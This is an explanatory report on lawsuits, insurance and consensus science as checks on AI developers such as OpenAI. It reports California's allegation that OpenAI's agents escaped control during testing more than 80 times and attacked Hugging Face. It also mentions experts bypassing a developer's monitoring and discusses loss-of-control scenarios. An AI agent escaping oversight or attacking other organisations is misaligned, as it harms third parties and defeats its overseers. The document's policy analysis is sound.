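A San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets the families share lawyers and document requests, so OpenAI can't wear them down one at a time as the cigarette makers did with smokers. It is also slow, and the judge in charge approved the families' legal team only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the law's ability to hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

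*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped to file a dozen suits against OpenAI, filed four more in October. One is from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April. They want limits on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Such impact litigation tries to change an industry's conduct as well as compensate the plaintiff. If a court granted the parents' request, OpenAI would need something close to a licence to serve children.

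Developers have two broad defences that could end such cases early. One is the constitutional right to free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, saying she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the mother and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Settlements help the families who sue, but they often leave the legal question unresolved for later cases.

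The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the answers, and the law's two main authors have said it doesn't cover chatbots. Character Technologies didn't rely on it in the Florida case. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argued that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided. The victims' lawyers have since amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

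The suits may already have had some effect without a verdict. Within a month of the Raine filing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was encouraged by what OpenAI had done in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI added parental alerts and later withdrew GPT-4o. Bad publicity and customers' complaints also pushed the company toward these changes.

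### Suits by state governments

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. It brought ten counts and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but closely coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and that Iowa added a count about how the company tests autonomous agents.

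A state that sues OpenAI for deception can avoid much of the argument about causation in Raine, because it has to show that OpenAI misled consumers but usually doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. States had a similar advantage over individual smokers in lawsuits against tobacco companies. Scientific evidence about the product is also useful in a different way, because a failed safety test can show that a statement was misleading even if nobody got hurt.

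California's suit comes closest to addressing the risks that concern AI safety researchers. On 16 November, Bonta sued over the attack on Hugging Face and over OpenAI's training and testing of models. California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* calls this conduct a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

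The penalties could be trivial. California wants $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI said it was spending each day to search its records for similar incidents. The court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order about isolation and monitoring would probably matter more than the penalties.

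Public nuisance law has a mixed record against large industries. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring former lead-paint manufacturers to pay to clean up old houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. More recently, a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against social media companies, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. Bonta has an advantage because the law expressly lets public officials sue to stop a nuisance, but he still has to persuade the court that attacks on several organisations endanger the public as a whole.

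### What discovery has produced

Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI subpoenas. According to the office's complaint, OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest and to punish the company if it refuses.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows that a losing plaintiff can still inform the public. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, objected to its change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. OpenAI won, but papers from the case are public. They include private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, considered making it a for-profit company. Another founder, Ilya Sutskever, testified under oath about a 52-page memo he had written to the board, which accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying.

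The papers from Musk's lawsuit help people study how OpenAI governs itself, but they contain little about what its models can do. Musk's lawyers asked for evidence about promises and money because their case required it. A watchdog who wants safety tests has to find a lawsuit in which those tests are relevant, such as California's.

Copyright suits have produced evidence that AI researchers can't normally get. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news organisations and authors a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. A similar sample could help experts in the Raine case estimate how often ChatGPT mishandles conversations about suicide. But a confidentiality order limits who can read the conversations, and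 many users would object to strangers reading them, even with names removed.

Plaintiffs can also use testimony from one case in another. The Raines' complaint cites a hearing in the copyright litigation at which OpenAI explained how it trains models to refuse dangerous requests. The family used the explanation to argue that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations. Watchdogs can likewise use any transcript on the public docket, even if they aren't a party to the case. They can also ask a judge to unseal papers and urge attorneys general to make publication a condition of any settlement, as Minnesota did.

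### Could a lawsuit stop a training run?

Suppose a nonprofit with 500,000 members learns that a developer will start training a much more capable model next month. It asks a federal court to block the training run because the model might escape human control and cause a global catastrophe.

The nonprofit would first have to show standing, the right to bring a suit. In US federal courts, this requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court could prevent or repair. A small probability of harm is sometimes enough. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, even though the rule gave each person only about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or more of them would probably develop the disease.

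If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone were 1 percent, the expected number of deaths among the nonprofit's members would be 5,000. That average is misleading because there would be a 99 percent chance that no member died, whereas in the pesticide case some members would almost certainly get cancer. The cancer figure also came from established models of how sunlight affects skin, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

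A closer precedent is a 2008 suit in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the remaining plaintiff had no standing, since he had shown only a speculative fear and an American court couldn't control the European laboratory. Critics of AI would be in a better position on both points, because American courts have power over American developers and several developers' leaders have said the danger is real. But a judge could easily decide that a general warning isn't evidence of an imminent injury from one training run.

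The nonprofit might be able to sue over a smaller injury. In 1978 the Supreme Court let people who lived near planned nuclear plants challenge a limit on the industry's liability for accidents. They could sue because ordinary operation of the plants would warm nearby lakes and release some radiation. Similarly, a member of the nonprofit who lives beside a data centre could sue over exhaust from its gas turbines. But air pollution law would let the judge order cleaner turbines, not stop the training.

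Besides standing, the nonprofit would need a law it could enforce against the training run, and SB 53 isn't one. A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a kind of harm that the general public doesn't share. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using, let anyone sue until 2004, when voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property.

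If the case got past these obstacles, experts would have to testify about the danger. Federal judges ask whether an expert's method is testable and has a known error rate, and whether other specialists accept it. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would have trouble showing any of these things. But if an expert had repeatedly bypassed the developer's monitoring system, they could describe the attempts and let the other side repeat them. That evidence would probably be admissible, but it would prove only that the monitoring was weak.

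To get a court to halt a training run before trial, the nonprofit would have to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The Supreme Court required this in 2008, when it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales. Federal rules also normally require plaintiffs to put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges sometimes waive this for nonprofits, but a judge might hesitate to do so when a delay could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

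The suit would therefore almost certainly fail. A state would have a better chance if it used past break-ins as evidence and asked for something narrower, such as better isolation of agents during training. A judge could appoint an independent expert to check that the company complied. Unlike METR at Anthropic, this expert would answer to the court, and the company couldn't end the arrangement. California's suit already has most of these features, but it began only after the agents had attacked other organisations.

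### Proposals to make liability stronger

Some lawyers want developers to pay for serious harm whether or not they were careless. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Supporters argue that a developer knows more than any judge about which precautions work, and will choose better ones if it has to pay for every failure. Opponents reply that developers would also pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, and that small companies and makers of open-weight models would suffer most. Plaintiffs would still struggle to prove that a developer's model caused the harm.

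No lawsuit can make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compensating for this by increasing damages in smaller cases that come close to disaster. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss that nobody could collect, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller incident that reaches court, the judge would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages ($1 billion divided by 0.1) for the developer to face the full expected cost.

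The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, and a jury would have no reliable way to choose that number. California law also allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. If the smaller incident cost $50 million, Weil's formula would set punitive damages at 200 times that amount. Legislators could change the state rule but not the constitutional limit.

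Statutes can also remove particular obstacles. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Another lets people harmed by violations of the state's rules for companion chatbots sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, which would settle one of the arguments in the Florida State University suits. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

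The most useful change for outside watchdogs would be a right to enforce disclosure rules themselves. Under California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, anyone can sue a business that fails to warn people about certain toxic chemicals, after giving officials 60 days to act. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, so the person suing doesn't need to be ill. A similar right under SB 53 would let a watchdog challenge a missing safety report before anyone got hurt. But Proposition 65 has also let lawyers make a business of collecting fees from quick settlements over minor violations. An AI law could reduce this by limiting suits to large developers and requiring some evidence when a suit is filed.

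### What scientists can add

Scientists can help most with causation. If people exposed to something suffer an injury RR times as often as similar people who weren't exposed, the share of the exposed group's injuries due to the exposure is (RR − 1) / RR. With the ninefold to tenfold risk in the Surgeon General's report, smoking explains about 90 percent of average smokers' lung cancers. If heavy use of a chatbot made suicide 1.5 times as likely, it would explain only a third of the suicides among heavy users. That figure alone wouldn't be enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the injury.

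A family's lawyers could add evidence about the individual. Unlike the smoking cases, the chatbot cases have a word-for-word record of the exposure. Psychiatrists can read it alongside the person's medical history and judge how the conversations affected him, though they will know the outcome and may be too quick to see causes for it.

People who are already in distress may use chatbots more, so simply comparing heavy and light users would exaggerate a chatbot's effect. Changes to a model allow a better comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Researchers with access to the chat records could check whether signs of suicidal planning rose during those days and fell afterwards. Users didn't choose the dates, so a rise or fall would be less likely to come from a difference in who was using ChatGPT. But so short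 a period would include too few deaths to measure an effect on suicide itself.

Courts can also make it possible to test a model after its developer withdraws it. An expert would need the weights of the exact version, the developer's hidden instructions to it, and whatever it had stored about the user. The expert could then replay a conversation 1,000 times up to a critical message and count the dangerous answers, which would show whether the answer in the transcript was rare or typical. The replay couldn't show what the user would have done after a better answer. Plaintiffs have to ask for the model early, because the company might otherwise delete it.

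The same method can test a safer design by replaying the conversations with a proposed safeguard switched on. The expert also has to measure how often the safeguard would interrupt harmless conversations. The Raines cite an accuracy of up to 99.8 percent for OpenAI's software that detects self-harm content. But among 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of whom show signs of suicidal planning, software that misjudged 0.2 percent of each group would correctly flag almost 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 1.6 million others.

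Ending a conversation or calling a parent after one flag would therefore be wrong more often than right. That error rate is a weak defence in Adam's case, because the software allegedly flagged him 377 times. An expert could test a rule that acts only after several flags and report how many emergencies it would miss. A jury could then compare OpenAI's design with a specific alternative, including its drawbacks.

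## Insurers as a source of pressure

A company that expects lawsuits will usually try to insure against them, and its insurer then has money at stake in how careful the company is. Insurers can also enforce demands in a way that outside critics can't. In the nineteenth century, a factory owner could refuse to let a campaigner examine his steam boiler, but he could lose his insurance if he turned away the insurer's inspector.

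Insurers can make customers safer mainly by charging riskier ones more, inspecting them, making cover conditional on certain precautions, or refusing to insure them. But insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers reduce harm overall only if their safety efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, though the company did not fund the article. Liability insurers also care only about harm that a customer has to pay for, and for AI, that depends on how courts decide pending lawsuits.

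### Steam boilers

In April 1865, boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat carrying Union soldiers home, and more than 1,100 people died. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards, looking for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves. The company could cancel the policy if the owner didn't make repairs. It spent a large share of its premiums on inspections. It also published a magazine, *The Locomotive*, which regularly listed boiler explosions around the country, including those of boilers it had not insured.

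Insurance alone didn't stop boiler explosions. Around 1900, hundreds of American boilers still exploded every year. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state introduced compulsory rules for boilers. Ten years later, engineers published a national code, which other states adopted. Many states also let insurers' inspectors certify boilers in place of government inspectors. Better steel and the switch to electric motors helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall in explosions was due to insurers.

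Boilers suited insurers well. Factories used thousands of similar ones, an explosion in one town didn't cause another elsewhere, and the damage seldom went far beyond the building. A trained inspector could also find many faults with simple tools.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear reactors had almost none of these advantages in 1957. Utilities and reactor makers told Congress they would not build commercial plants without protection from lawsuits after a large accident. Insurers pooled their money but would cover only about $60 million per plant (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives a range of $50 million to $65 million). The Price-Anderson Act made operators of large reactors buy that cover, added $500 million of federal money, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. A Brookhaven study that year had put the property damage from a severe accident at $7 billion, in which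 case victims would have received about 8 cents per dollar lost.

Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, and other critics used the Act against the nuclear industry by asking why nobody would fully insure against an accident it called practically impossible. The question was effective because insurers did not oppose nuclear power. But their reluctance was weak evidence that an accident was likely, since insurers also limit cover for very rare events when they have no records to base a price on and the claims would bankrupt them. The Act better supported a more modest claim, that nobody had shown the risk was small enough to insure.

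The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability in 1978, and Congress has since extended the Act to 2065. Congress also changed who pays for an accident. Each plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor operators together must contribute up to roughly $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which was within the limit of the private insurance.

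The cap didn't stop insurers from inspecting. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes how nuclear insurers send their own engineers to plants and share recommendations with the operators. One of these insurers, a mutual owned by its customers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the firing of the utility's two top executives.

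### Loss records, independent losses and a worst case

An insurer needs records of past losses to set a price. Suppose it sells 100 one-year policies and pays one claim. The true yearly chance of a claim could be from about 0.03 percent to 5.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so the fair price for $1 million of cover could be from about $300 to $54,000. After 10,000 policies and 100 claims, the range for the yearly chance narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

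The losses also have to be mostly independent. Suppose each of the 10,000 policies has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss:

- **Expected total:** 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million.
- **Standard deviation if the losses are independent:** $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million. An insurer with $130 million could pay every claim in nearly any year.
- **If every customer has the loss at once:** the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion.

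The insurer would need $10 billion available to be sure of paying in the correlated case. If investors wanted 10 percent a year for putting up that money, each customer would have to pay about $110,000 for $1 million of cover, eleven times the expected loss.

Real losses usually fall between these extremes. Even if the correlation between any two policies is only 0.01, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 9,999 × 0.01), from about $10 million to $100 million.

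An insurer must also know the most it might have to pay. It can set a limit in the policy, but then the customer or the victims bear any losses above the limit. Trout estimates that even the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

AI can fail all three tests. Losses so far range from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause claims from all of them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error, as The Decoder reported in *Major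 insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Insurers also have the same problem with access as the critics. They can't easily see how customers use AI, and they can't test a powerful model such as Mythos when its developer restricts it. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### The market in 2026

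Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Since 1 January 2026, optional clauses have let US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from this coverage. The Insurance Services Office wrote the clauses. About 82 percent of US property and casualty policies use its standard wording, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. More than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests.

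An approval doesn't mean the insurer has used the exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use the one it had filed for. Others drafted broader wording, such as W.R. Berkley's, which would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff could therefore strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint.

Specialist insurers are selling some of the missing cover, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Hartford Steam Boiler, now part of Munich Re, began offering AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026.

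*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed map of this market. It compares each of 55 AI threats with each of 26 insurance products and exclusions.

| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Says it covers the threat | 243 | 52.7 percent |
| Unclear under the policy | 127 | 27.5 percent |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7 percent |
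| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | — |

The 52.7 percent probably overstates the real cover, because the researchers accepted insurers' marketing claims and didn't read the signed policies. An October 2025 table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, shows much less cover. It pairs 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The results are compatible because Leung and colleagues included 14 products and endorsements designed to cover AI, and a business without any of these has much less protection.

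Companies don't necessarily insure against what goes wrong most often, either. A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. No product covered the losses that customers of many insurers would suffer if one shared model failed.

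Much of the remaining cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC sells such products, but if its figure is even roughly right, insurers are carrying a large risk they haven't charged for.

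### What frontier developers insure

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement, which it agreed to pay from its own funds, was five times as large. CSIS also mentions reports that Anthropic was considering using investors' money for future settlements, and that both companies had looked into captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive sets money aside for claims, but it gives outsiders a reason to inspect the company only if it passes some of the risk to other insurers.

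Insurers can't put much pressure on the richest developers, because these companies can manage without insurance. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, because their net assets and yearly revenues run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Who feels the pressure

The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a hospital with a chatbot or a shop with an automated sales agent. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Major developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but usually not claims for injury, discrimination or damage caused by an agent. If the hospital's insurer excludes AI, the hospital itself may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes.

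The hospital could respond by having staff check the chatbot's answers, limiting what the system may do, or not using AI at all. Some insurers now ask about a company's AI rules, access controls and staff training, but one industry member told Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, that he couldn't confirm these were a standard test for cover yet. Such measures could prevent a lot of ordinary harm, but they would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during training, because the hospital has no say in how the model is trained.

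Customers could pass insurers' pressure on to developers by asking for test results and better contract terms. But few companies sell frontier models, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers. The lack of insurance threatened to stop reactor construction in 1957, whereas AI developers have carried on without full coverage.

Critics can still use insurers' decisions as evidence. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase, and a critic can quote that to a legislator who thinks the danger is imaginary. As with Price-Anderson, this evidence calls for caution, because an exclusion may show only that the insurer doesn't trust its estimate of the risk or wants to avoid paying claims.

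### Compulsory cover and the liability cap

A law could make developers buy insurance whether or not they need it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators. Trout proposed a version in 2024 in which developers would be liable for a catastrophe even if they had been careful, victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap total liability. In a 2025 article, he proposed limiting the requirement to catastrophic risks at a few large developers. He preferred that one specialised insurer or a mutual provide the cover, and he proposed banning pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

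Insurers have more reason to inspect a developer when the policy is larger. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to look for signs of the larger one. A policy that covered billions of dollars in losses would justify paying experts to test the developer's safeguards.

The usual objection to a liability cap is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an expected $250 million in damage each year. With a $20 billion cap, it would save the developer only $10 million a year in expected payments, so a company that considered only its own costs would skip it.

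Trout replies that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. Without a legal cap, a developer with $100 billion in assets would save an expected $50 million a year in this example by taking the precaution, so it would take it. His reply therefore works only if the cap is higher than the developer's assets, which is what he recommends. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful. But a $200 billion cap is ten times his estimate of what private insurers can cover, so a mutual or the government would have to provide much of the rest. Insurers could restore some of the incentive to take precautions by charging safer developers less, if they had a good way to tell which developers were safer.

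Even with a cap on their liability, nuclear operators have a reason to be careful, because a meltdown destroys their own plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid to the public. An AI developer might keep its weights and data centres after its model caused a disaster elsewhere, although customers could leave and governments could intervene.

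### A federal backstop

Private insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the IRA bombed London in the early 1990s and again after the attacks of September 2001. Britain and the United States each responded with a government-backed scheme for the largest losses. CSIS proposes a similar scheme for AI, with layers like those of the current Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents. AIUC's July report sketches private cover of about $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses beyond both.

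This order would keep some of the developers' and insurers' own money at risk. But if the government charged too little for its share, taxpayers would subsidise dangerous models. The law would also have to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over $1.4 billion until January 2024, because the insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied.

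The nuclear comparison has limits too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI. But the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to appear last of six possible arrangements, partly because no AI failure has yet forced politicians to create one.

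### Audits with an insurer's money at stake

AIUC already combines insurance with inspection. To get its cover, a company must meet AIUC's own safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check its compliance every quarter. One of AIUC's founders came from Anthropic and another had been METR's chief operating officer, according to Fortune (2025), so AIUC knows the field well but has close ties to it.

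CSIS wants governments to license independent bodies to do this kind of checking. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would shop around for a lenient auditor, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that a licence can forbid conflicts of interest, and that an insurer relying on the audit would lose money if the audit was wrong. The insurer's safeguard is missing when a developer covers its own losses.

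Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers will check how their customers manage risk. The essay *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* treats it as a success, because applicants have to answer long questionnaires about their security and can earn lower premiums. In 2025, however, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and paid ransoms that may have financed more attacks. According to Trout, insurers also helped customers hire lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Hiding it can reduce what a company owes without preventing any harm, and it makes an outside watchdog's work harder.

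Schwarcz and Wolff, AIUC and CSIS all support collecting standard records of AI incidents. CSIS proposes a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one for near misses in aviation, along with compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. But it suggests Congress could shield reports from court discovery and records requests. The aviation database publishes its reports with identifying details removed. Unless the law required officials to do the same with AI reports, insurers might get the loss data they need while critics got nothing.

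## Scientific consensus reports

Insurers, judges and legislators have to decide which scientists to believe, but few of them can read the research themselves. In a consensus report, a panel of scientists gathers the studies on a question and states what the evidence supports and how confident the panel is, so officials have a finding they can cite. The best-known American example is the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

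### The 1964 report on smoking

In June 1961 the American Cancer Society and three other private health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. A year later Surgeon General Luther Terry announced a committee of experts. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* describes how he invited the four organisations, the American Medical Association, two federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute to nominate members. Two tobacco industry representatives helped draw up the criteria for the study, according to the Cancer History Project. Each organisation could strike names off the list without giving a reason, and nobody who had already taken a position on tobacco could serve. Cigarette makers would therefore have had trouble claiming Terry had chosen their opponents.

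The ten members spent 14 months reviewing more than 7,000 articles. Some covered studies that followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers, and others covered direct examinations of the body. For example, the pathologist Oscar Auerbach had studied airway tissue from 1,500 dead people and found abnormalities that correlated with how much they had smoked, according to American Heritage.

Nobody could run a trial that made people smoke, so the committee needed rules for deciding when a statistical link amounts to a cause. It used five, which the health-care journal AJMC describes in an article on the report's fiftieth anniversary:

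- **Consistency:** Do different studies find the same link?
- **Strength:** How much more common is the disease among smokers?
- **Specificity:** How closely does this exposure go with this disease?
- **Timing:** Does the exposure come first?
- **Coherence:** Does the link fit what else scientists know about the disease?

The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong on most of these criteria. Heavy smokers had at least twenty times the risk of non-smokers, and the risk rose with years of smoking and fell after people quit. The evidence was weakest on specificity, because smokers also had higher rates of many other diseases.

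The committee varied its confidence with the evidence. The CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* records that it called smoking a cause of lung cancer in men but only a probable cause in women. It also called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement that later Surgeons General reversed. Brown & Williamson, whose top lawyer privately called nicotine addictive in 1963, had considered giving the committee its nicotine research but withheld it. The committee therefore made its most important mistake on a question where a company had relevant unpublished evidence.

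The Federal Trade Commission proposed warnings on packets and in advertisements a week after the report came out. Congress replaced the proposal with a milder law in 1965, which required packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous" and barred the agency for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. A ban on television and radio advertising took effect in January 1971. The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968, though some of that rise may have come before the report. Smoking itself changed more slowly, falling from about 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to 33 percent in 1980.

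An earlier Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, said in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but no comparable law followed. By 1964 the published literature was larger, and Terry had a panel whose members both sides had accepted. In 1957 doctors already recorded lung cancer deaths, so scientists could measure the outcome, and Congress already had the power to regulate cigarettes. One case can't show which of these four conditions mattered most, but a consensus report on AI would be in a weaker position without them.

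### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment and came out in February. Yoshua Bengio chaired a writing team of more than 30 people, who had full control of the text. People nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, as did reviewers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

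The contributors held a wide range of views. The report's senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such fears are a poor guide to policy. But many contributors, including Bengio, had taken public positions on AI's dangers. Terry's rule against prior positions would exclude most of the field's leading researchers. The report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most leading frontier developers are based.

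Much has been published on some risks, such as AI-generated fraud, and little on others. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments and theory. They reported that some experts find loss of control implausible while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. They traced the disagreement to whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use that ability, and whether people will give them the opportunity. They concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control.

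The report uses four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate until AI matches people at most or all mental work. The OECD considers all four plausible. A legislator can use the scenarios to check whether a law would still make sense if progress were unexpectedly fast or slow, but can't cite them as a finding that AI will soon be dangerous.

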